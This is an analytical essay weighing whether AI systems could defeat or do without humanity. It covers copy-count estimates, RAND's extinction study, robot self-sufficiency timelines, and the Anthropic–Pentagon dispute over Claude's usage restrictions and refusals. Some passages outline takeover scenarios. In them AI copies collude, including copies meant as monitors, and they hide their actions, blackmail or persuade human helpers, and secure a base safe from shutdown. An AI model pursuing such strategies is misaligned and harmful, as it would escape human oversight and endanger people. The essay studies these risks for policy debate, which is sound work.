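Hume was explaining how a few rulers control a large population. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers what would happen if AI systems were the large population. He leaves aside why they might attack humanity and asks whether they would win if they cooperated. He thinks systems about as capable as skilled people could win because there would be so many of them, whereas many writers assume that the AI would have to be superintelligent and invent some overwhelming weapon.

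His estimate depends on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He supposes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, at the very end of the period that the force argument covers. It takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

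or a little over 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for one year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run, so that there might soon be billions. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could attack us only through the internet, and thinks we would be right to worry about such people.

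The numbers for today's models are much smaller. Companies seldom publish the details of their best systems, but Meta published them for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Running it at 50 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) a second takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second.

| System | Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies for a year |
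|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's human-level AI | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 300 million |
| Llama 3.1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10¹³ | 30,000 |
| A model with 100 times the training that costs the same to run | 4 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹³ | 3 million |

These are rough figures. A model that produces 50 tokens a second writes much faster than any person, so one copy might do the work of several people on the tasks it can manage. Many newer models use only part of their network for each token, so each copy needs less computing power. Companies can also run a model on more computers than they trained it on. Still, 30,000 copies would be closer in number to the staff of a large company than to the population of a nation.

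The quality of the copies matters more. Karnofsky assumes each one can do anything a person could do remotely, but the agents of late 2026 still do poorly at work that calls for judgment. Current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to the summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That assessment dates from February, and agents have improved quickly since then.

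Even in large numbers, AI systems would still depend on people, because hundreds of millions of copies would need big data centres, which governments could find and switch off or bomb. Karnofsky accepts this, and says the AI systems would first need a headquarters safe from shutdown. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting property for them, pretend to do normal work on a company's servers, or use military equipment that people had already put under their control. People who helped might not be acting against their own interest, since the AI systems could promise to treat them well after the takeover. More copies would make more attempts to find helpers, but each attempt would give someone another chance to report it.

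The copies would also have to cooperate with each other, including those that people were using to watch for trouble, and reward-seeking copies would be unreliable allies. Karnofsky compares such cooperation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid doomed attacks on the government until they see a chance to act together.

### Why destruction needs less than rule

A few false orders might start a war even if they could never sustain a government, because destruction doesn't require continued obedience. In that respect, killing a great many people is easier than ruling them, though killing everyone is much harder.

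In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to work out whether an AI could do it. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes their study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for ways to prove it wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They considered three scenarios:

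- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive, because humanity is too numerous and too widely spread.
- **Engineered diseases.** The team considered this a plausible threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
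- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable if an AI arranged their production on a huge scale without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last because some people would survive the first attack, and the AI would have to pursue them after society had collapsed.

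An AI with a different aim would need less. Apart from the objective itself, the requirements compare roughly as follows:

| What the AI needs | To rule people | To kill a great many | To kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of physical systems | Lasting control, mostly through the people who run them | Perhaps one system, briefly | Enough to reach every survivor |
| Human help | For as long as it rules, though not necessarily in secret | Perhaps a few people, until the attack | Secret help until it is too late to stop the attack |
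| Ability to carry on without people | No, since its subjects can do the work | Only if it wants to outlast a collapse | Yes |

Vermeer writes that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that it is not absurd to think AI could cause it. He considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) also emphasises that AI could do considerable damage if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. The RAND team nevertheless opposed halting AI development, because people care about its benefits. It recommended fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring of pandemics, and research on AI safety.

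The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a superintelligence need not be limited to methods that three researchers could think of. It also argued that RAND had set the bar too high, because conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. The group argued that once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone.

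The comparison supports the distinction between extinction and takeover, but it leaves out the four days of fighting before the bombing and the German army already in the country, ready to occupy it. An AI that could destroy a city might extort money or computers by threatening to destroy another, but it would have no army ready to govern the survivors.

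## How long AI will depend on human workers

An AI that killed everyone would have to maintain its own computers. RAND's extinction study listed the ability to keep operating without people among the four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, and premise 2 of the force argument is that no AI has this ability yet. Whether that will still be true in 2036 depends on how quickly robots improve and how quickly factories can make them.

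### What keeps a data centre running

Large AI models run in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised computers. The last column of the table below shows roughly how soon a data centre would have problems if the people in each row stopped working.

| Need | Who provides it now | When the shortage would bite |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power station operators, grid controllers, repair crews, fuel suppliers | Hours to days, once the backup generators ran dry |
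| Cooling | Technicians who maintain pumps, chillers and water systems | Minutes after a serious fault |
| Transport | Lorry drivers, ship crews, dock workers | Days for fuel, months for spare parts |
| Repair | Staff who replace failed processors, cables and power supplies | Weeks to months, as faults piled up |
| Mining and refining | Miners, smelter and chemical workers | Months, once stocks ran out |
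| New chips | Engineers at a few very complex factories, mostly in East Asia, and at the firms that equip them | Years, as the old chips wore out |

Faults are common in large AI training runs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest version of Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 processors, and hardware problems caused most of them.

According to the *dependence argument*, an AI would disable itself if it killed these workers or turned them against it. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economist Noah Smith writes that an AI would have to control mining and refining, chip factories, data centres and the manufacture of robots before it could safely do without people. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls an AI population with all of this "self-sufficient". Her test, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, is whether the AI systems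 could keep their power stations going, repair whatever broke, and eventually mine quartz and turn it into new chips if a plague killed every human.

In the formula for when an AI would rebel, dependence on human workers lowers *W*, the value of winning. The AI in the earlier example gets 10 from complying and 100 from winning, so it rebels if its chance of success is above 10%. If a revolt would cut off its power supply within a month, winning might be worth only 12, and the AI would rebel only if its chance were above about 83%. If winning were worth less than 10, it would comply even if it were certain to succeed.

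That calculation assumes the AI cares what happens next month. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task might not mind shutting down afterwards. The argument is also much stronger against AI exterminating people than against AI ruling them.

### What robots can do in 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. Most of these robots are mechanical arms that stay in one place and repeat a task such as welding or lifting, while people set them up and repair them. Factories have an average of 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, according to the International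 Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). South Korea has the highest ratio, with 1,066 per 10,000, or about one robot for every nine employees.

To replace power station staff, an AI would need more adaptable machines. Humanoid robots are the obvious candidates because they could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people. Manufacturers sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most did specialised work, and many needed a person to operate them remotely.

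Sales have grown quickly since then, though the counts differ. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids of all sizes in the first half of 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a figure of 19,100.

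The two also disagree about where the robots went. IDC thinks about 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data, while TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. Some of the gap may come from how they classify customers. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* (2026), manufacturers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, and most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. Robots that entertain theme park visitors are in commercial use, but they are no closer to being able to run a power station.

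The humanoid robots now at work have narrow jobs. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at a warehouse in Georgia. At another customer's sites, it moved about 25,000 with roughly 98% accuracy, which would mean about 500 mistakes if accuracy was counted per box. BMW used Figure AI's robots for 11 months to load more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a car plant. Sellers points out that each of these robots did one task in one controlled area. That work is quite different from finding and fixing a fault in a flooded substation.

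Forecasts for humanoid robots over the next few years range widely. Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have them in regular production work in factories and supply chains by 2028. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted in April that annual shipments would pass 510,000 by 2030, and by October IDC had raised its forecast to 750,000. Elon Musk says Tesla will need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year, but his schedules often slip.

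### The case for an industrial explosion

These forecasts mostly extend what companies are doing now. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask what would happen if AI could direct physical work as well as the best human workers and managers do. Their central idea is that robot factories could build more robot factories, making growth self-reinforcing. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe the paper as a rough note and say they have limited confidence in its methods.

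Davidson and Hadshar expect people to do the physical work at first, perhaps wearing cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch and tell them what to do next. They guess that this could double workers' productivity and triple companies' productivity, and that office workers who lost their jobs to AI might double the manual workforce. They think these changes together could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over tasks one by one until they could do all of them, including making more robots. Much later, very small machines might build things even faster.

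The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long a doubling would take once AI ran the factories:

- **From existing factories.** Each year American manufacturing adds value equal to about half of what its buildings and machines are worth. If all of that went into more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
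- **From the cost of a robot.** A humanoid that worked day and night, and twice as well as an average labourer, would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories take time and money to build, which stretches this to between one and two years, but AI would also save the cost of human engineers and planners, which brings it back to about one.

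Their main estimate is therefore about a year, though they end one appendix with the more cautious "a few years". Neither figure is absurd, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number roughly every two years when demand was high.

Growth might then accelerate, because most products get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. They think doublings could eventually take days or weeks. As evidence, they cite fruit flies, which have brains and can move about, and which double in number within days under good conditions, and rats, which take about six weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits natural resources might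 set.

The fruit flies show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they are weak evidence about when anyone will build a machine that can do it. The estimate of one year is more relevant, but it starts from the point when robots can already do any physical job a person can, and it relies on averages. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow kind of equipment could hold up everything else. In chipmaking, an obvious candidate is the machine that prints the most advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes it, using parts from a large network of specialised suppliers.

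### How many doublings it would take

Suppose there are *R* robots now, that replacing some share of human labour would take *N*, and that the stock doubles every *d* years. The time needed is

*d* × log₂(*N* / *R*)

At 152 robots per 10,000 factory employees, 5 million robots correspond to about 330 million employees. To do half the world's factory work, robots would have to do the work of 165 million people. If each robot does the work of one person, the number of robots has to grow 33-fold, which takes about five doublings.

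Counting robot arms as workers is generous, since an arm that welds car doors can't do much else. The last column therefore starts from 100,000 humanoids, which is probably more than exist today. Their number would have to double about eleven times.

| Doubling time | Years from 5 million industrial robots | Years from 100,000 humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years (roughly the recent pace for industrial robots) | 35 | 77 |
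| 2 years | 10 | 22 |
| 1 year | 5 | 11 |
| 1 year at first, halving after every three doublings | 4 | 5½ |

The doubling time matters far more than the number of workers to be replaced. Replacing all factory employees instead of half would add only one doubling, and including farmers, builders, miners and drivers might add about three more. But a doubling time of one year is a large assumption. If humanoid shipments grow steadily to IDC's figure of 750,000 a year, there will be about 1.5 million humanoids at the end of 2030, or one for every 220 factory employees.

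The example's target is also wrong in one respect, because most factory workers make things like cars, clothes and furniture, which an AI could do without. An AI would need far fewer robots to maintain itself, but they would have to do every job from the mine to the data centre. A few jobs that no robot could do might delay self-sufficiency longer than a shortage of robots would.

### When the fast growth could start

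The faster rows of the table apply only after AI can direct robots about as well as people use their own bodies, so it matters when very capable AI arrives. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the well-known forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published a blog post that moved its estimates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress a good deal. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, by which they mean that it could automate all white-collar work.

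Lifland and colleagues draw their main evidence from METR. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Several simpler methods, such as extrapolating the share of its research that Anthropic has automated, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

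This is a lot to rest on one estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues also wrote the post quickly and said it might contain modelling errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusions. The group's view of the pace of progress has changed before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and by July they had revised this to about 75%. By November they thought AI was accelerating research five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measures, so the results don't contradict each other, but a forecast that changes this much in a year could easily change again.

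Even if they are right, a superhuman AI researcher would still need people or robots to do physical work. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master physical work later than mental work, partly because there is much less data to learn it from, and partly because a company can copy a new AI model in minutes but would need years to make millions of robots. If AI could direct robots expertly from the start of 2028 and the number of robots doubled every year, the industrial robots in the table would reach the target in 2033 and the humanoids in 2039. If the number doubled every two years, they would reach it in 2038 and 2050. If AI could not direct robots expertly until 2034, no row in the table would reach the target by 2036. So, judged by this target, AI should still depend on human workers ten years from now unless very capable AI arrives soon and robots then multiply far faster than industrial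 robots ever have.

Some people think both will happen, at least on the scale an AI would need to survive. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers it plausible that a self-sufficient AI population will exist within five to ten years. Timothy Lee debated her for Asterisk. According to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, he thinks it could take 50 years or more, because robotics and self-driving cars have progressed more slowly than people expected.

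Decent evidence supports Lee's side. Agility charges employers about $500,000 to try out its robot Digit in their own buildings. The International Federation of Robotics blames slow adoption on unsettled safety standards, the expense of training and maintaining the machines, and the difficulty of making them profitable, especially in factories. But this evidence is about today's robots, and a superhuman AI researcher might very quickly improve the software that controls them. It would have more trouble speeding up construction, since a new factory usually takes a year or two to build.

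AI that no longer needed human workers would not necessarily be able to win a fight against humans. In a forum post, Ajeya Cotra writes that takeover would become "trivial" well after that point, when every country relies on a fully automated military.

### Catastrophes that need no robots

Noah Smith accepts the dependence argument but has grown more worried about AI. In 2023 he argued that language models could not destroy humanity because they could only talk, so they would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach them how. In December 2025 he was still not very afraid, and argued that a superintelligence would probably live with people peacefully.

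Two months later, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) compared living alongside AI to sleeping next to a tiger. When readers asked why his tone had changed, he admitted that he had been in a bad mood because his pet rabbit was ill. But he also had a better reason, which was that he had failed to foresee that language models would write and run software by themselves. This ability gives them ways to do harm without persuading anyone.

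He still thought a robot uprising was a long way off, and that AI would need people "as its agents in the physical world for years to come". His new fears were about disasters that could happen sooner.

One danger is that farming could stop. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines run on software, and Smith expects AI to write nearly all of it before long. If that software failed, or an AI sabotaged it, people might begin to starve within weeks, and too few of them might still know how to repair the code. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which software developers learned a new tool, and those who had help from AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about the tool. So people may come to depend on AI while it still depends on human workers. Smith ranks this fear fairly low, because many companies make AI and people could probably use one system to repair the damage done by another.

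He worries most about engineered viruses. He imagines a terrorist who bypasses an AI's safeguards and uses it to design several viruses and take over automated laboratories to make them. He isn't sure this is possible, but he thinks competition will push laboratories to remove people from the process.

The dependence argument doesn't apply to a terrorist who wants to use AI to kill everyone, because such a person doesn't care whether the data centres keep running. This scenario does fit the force argument's conclusion that the danger comes from whoever controls AI, though it requires only one person rather than an army.

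Smith's remaining optimism about robots is less convincing. He expects an AI able to control the physical world to be wise enough to prefer cooperation, since cleverer people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. But rich societies may be peaceful partly because they gain so much from trading with each other, and an AI that no longer needed human labour would gain less from trading with us.

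### Workers who keep working

An AI that needs human workers does not need their approval. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Smith quotes, imagined an AI that orders materials by email and pays or persuades someone to mix them who never learns who the customer is. The people in the table of data centre jobs are in a similar position. A miner in Chile doesn't know which computers will contain his copper, and a power station operator doesn't ask what her customers are calculating. They might work for an AI for years without knowing it if they kept getting paid.

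Davidson and Hadshar's first stage weakens the dependence argument further, because people who take instructions from an AI all day could greatly increase its resources before it had a single capable robot. Those resources could then pay for the robots.

Threats might work too, but they require someone to carry them out. An AI could blackmail a manager with stolen emails, but to force a whole industry to keep working, it would need armed guards and would have to get them to obey.

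The Dutch railways are a discouraging example. After Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, railway staff kept the trains running for four years, including those that took Jews to the transit camp at Westerbork. The occupiers needed the railwaymen, but this protected nobody while the men kept working. In September 1944 the Dutch government in exile called a strike by radio, and about 30,000 employees stopped work. Germany brought in its own crews to run the trains it needed most, and blocked food shipments to the western cities in reprisal.

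An AI in 2026 would have no replacement crews, so it would soon stop running if the people who run the power stations and repair the servers refused to work for it. But they would have to know that they were working for it, believe that refusing was worth the risk, and act at about the same time, which the Dutch railwaymen could do because their government told them when to strike.

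## Why governments would refuse to share power with AI

Workers who wanted to stop serving an AI would need someone, most likely a government, to tell them when to strike. Premise 3 of the force argument implies that governments would be willing to do this, because they want to keep their power and would act against anything that threatened it.

### Thompson and Smith on private power

Ben Thompson made this argument most bluntly in a March 2026 essay for Stratechery. He starts from international law, which he calls fake because nobody can enforce it on states that disagree. The United States had just attacked Iran, but attacking North Korea would be far more dangerous because North Korea already has nuclear weapons. Thompson concludes that a few capabilities are powerful enough to limit what the US government can do, so it cares a great deal about who has them.

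Thompson then applies this to AI. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every reason to destroy it. If AI is that powerful, Anthropic is building a power base that might one day rival the military. Thompson concludes that either Anthropic leaves the final decision about how people use its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

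Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, argued that in a democracy elected leaders, not corporate executives, should control the military. Thompson agrees, but says his own point is cruder and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of democracy: "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it."

Noah Smith reached the same conclusion about a week into the dispute, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He starts from the monopoly on force that Weber described. If a private militia can defeat a state, the state can no longer make laws or protect anyone. This is why Americans may own guns but not a tank with a working main gun, and certainly not a nuclear bomb. One bomb wouldn't be enough to defeat the US military, but the military couldn't stop its owner from destroying a city.

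Smith argues that if Anthropic alone controlled a superintelligence, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies each controlled one, their heads would be warlords, and every government would be subordinate to them. No state would accept this, so he expects states to try to seize control of the most advanced AI as soon as it seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

### From a company to an AI

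Thompson and Smith were both writing about companies. Smith's emperor is explicitly a human being, since Smith assumes that the superintelligence doesn't become fully autonomous. Extending their reasoning to an AI that wanted power for itself also requires assuming that the government can identify the AI as a rival and coerce it.

Anthropic was easy to identify because Amodei exchanged emails with a senior defence official for months and announced his refusal in public. An AI that wanted power would have good reason to avoid doing either. It would also have less clear boundaries than a company, because many copies of one model can work for thousands of customers at once, including the government. If some copies misbehaved, officials might reasonably disagree about whether they were dealing with a rival, a faulty product or a foreign spy.

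Coercion works on a company because it has something to lose. As Thompson points out, Anthropic runs its models on computers belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which have military contracts, so the government could cripple Anthropic by telling them to stop hosting its models. Threats might not deter an AI with nothing to lose, but soldiers can still cut the power to its data centre, provided they know which one it is in and are willing to do without everything else that runs there.

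A government might also attack the industry that AI depends on. Thompson argues that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons and China can't buy the chips for it, China's best move would be to destroy the factories in Taiwan that make them.

An AI would be more vulnerable than a company in that it has no votes, constitutional rights or standing in court. But the company that owned it would have rights and could sue to keep it running, perhaps with the support of customers who relied on it. A government that wanted to stop an AI might therefore have to win a dispute with its owner first.

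### How the dispute over Claude began

Thompson and Smith were writing about the best recent example of such a dispute, between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited two uses in the Department's work:

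- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, for example, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.
- **Lethal autonomous warfare**, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for this.

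In autumn 2025 the Department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to back down and made two threats. He could designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that, according to Amodei, the government had never before applied to an American company. Alternatively, he could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. They make more sense together if the government mainly wanted control.

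Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth went further and said that no company doing business with the US military could do business with Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. Scientific American reported that OpenAI at first accepted the Department's demand for flexibility, then hastily added surveillance limits after protests from inside and outside the company.

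The independent power that provoked all this was very small. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms on the Department and could not see directly how the Department was using Claude. It even offered to state in the contract that it had no right "to control or veto" lawful military decisions, according to sworn testimony quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. A government that reacts this strongly to a contract clause seems unlikely to readily accept an AI that gives orders.

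But the same facts also count against a simple version of premise 3. The government had accepted those two restrictions for well over a year, and had given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance while they were in force. Then the people in charge changed their policy. Smith thinks the dispute is easiest to see as an ordinary partisan fight, because the administration regards Anthropic as left-wing. States may not tolerate a rival, but they aren't always consistent about what counts as one.

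### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a separate court. The rulings look contradictory, but both are in force.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
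| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department thought essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Effect | No government-wide ban, and contractors may deal with Anthropic | The Department may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors work on |

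In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Government lawyers had dropped their main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military had installed it. Their remaining argument was that the government could no longer trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin thought the government's behaviour didn't fit a real fear of sabotage, because the Department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and was still discussing work on its newer model, Mythos.

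The majority in Washington put more weight on how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks. He also raised the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had considered a case in which Claude refused requests from a public health agency. She noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

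The judges disagreed about the government's motives, but none disputed its right to choose its suppliers. Lin wrote that the Department was free to use whichever AI company it liked, but she objected to the attempt to cut Anthropic off from everyone else.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

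### Ball's criticism

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, criticizes the government but accepts much of its case. In an essay that Smith quotes at length, he agrees that private companies shouldn't set policy for the military, and that the military probably shouldn't sign contracts that let them. But two administrations did, and Ball thinks the rational response would have been to cancel the contract and explain why in public.

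The Department instead tried to keep others from doing business with Anthropic. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, it bypassed the ordinary ways of ending a contract and used a law the government rarely invokes. Ball thinks this attacked private property, a core principle of the American republic. He interprets the message to every investor and company as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He later joined an appeals court brief supporting Anthropic.

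The lawyer Joel Thayer defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that military planners face too much uncertainty if the supplier of a vital system reserves control over its lawful uses. Ball could accept nearly all of that, and the two differ mainly about how severely the government may penalise a supplier it no longer wants.

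Ball's criticism doesn't refute Thompson, who was predicting what states will do, not defending it. If anything, Ball describes a state behaving much as Thompson expected. But Ball also points out, as Thompson does not, that a government that uses its power this freely may discourage the companies it depends on and may become a greater danger than they are.

### What courts and contracts did

Nobody used guns or threatened to. Nine months after Thompson's essay, neither of his two outcomes has happened. Anthropic has kept its restrictions and still exists. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, although it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

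The contract let Anthropic refuse and lose only one customer. Courts then kept it from losing nearly everyone who dealt with the military. Judges have no soldiers, so their orders take effect only if officials obey. The officials in this case mostly argued in legal terms. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, who had led the Department's negotiations, said in September that the label still applied after Lin's ruling because the other designation was before a different court. Hume would have expected this, since he thought that command of force depends on beliefs about who has the right to give orders.

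Competition between AI companies gave the Department more freedom than either of Hegseth's threats did. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department, and it got much of what it wanted by turning to OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it now uses.

Thompson could fairly reply that the stakes were too low to test his argument. He wrote that current models obviously don't rival the military, and courts might defer to the government if they did. The appeals court has already shown some sign of this. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

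Even so, removing Claude took months. In mid-March the military was still using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran. The Department's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start replacing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, Michael said about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. By early October the Department had stopped using Claude, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

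That is about seven months from the president's order. At the recent rate of progress, the length of the tasks AI agents can finish would roughly quadruple in that time. The Department also had several advantages. It knew which product it wanted to remove, rival companies were eager to replace it, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Removing an AI that was trying to stay would presumably take longer.

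Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model and should have several. Having several protects the military if one company refuses its demands, but not against a fault that all the models share, such as opacity. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's own lawyers told Lin that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the Department to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. At the hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

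But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model, and it installed several other such models when it removed Claude. So although the dispute is good evidence that officials will act against a company that claims a say in military decisions, it is poor evidence that they will act against a machine because they can't predict what it will do, which Premise 3 also requires.

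### Other signs of the motive

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The agreement between Biden and Xi was a short statement with no means of verification, and it didn't bind their successors. Both leaders gave up little by agreeing, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of restraint, but fairly good evidence that leaders want to keep the most important decisions for themselves. It doesn't cover how far they may rely on AI for the warnings and advice behind those decisions.

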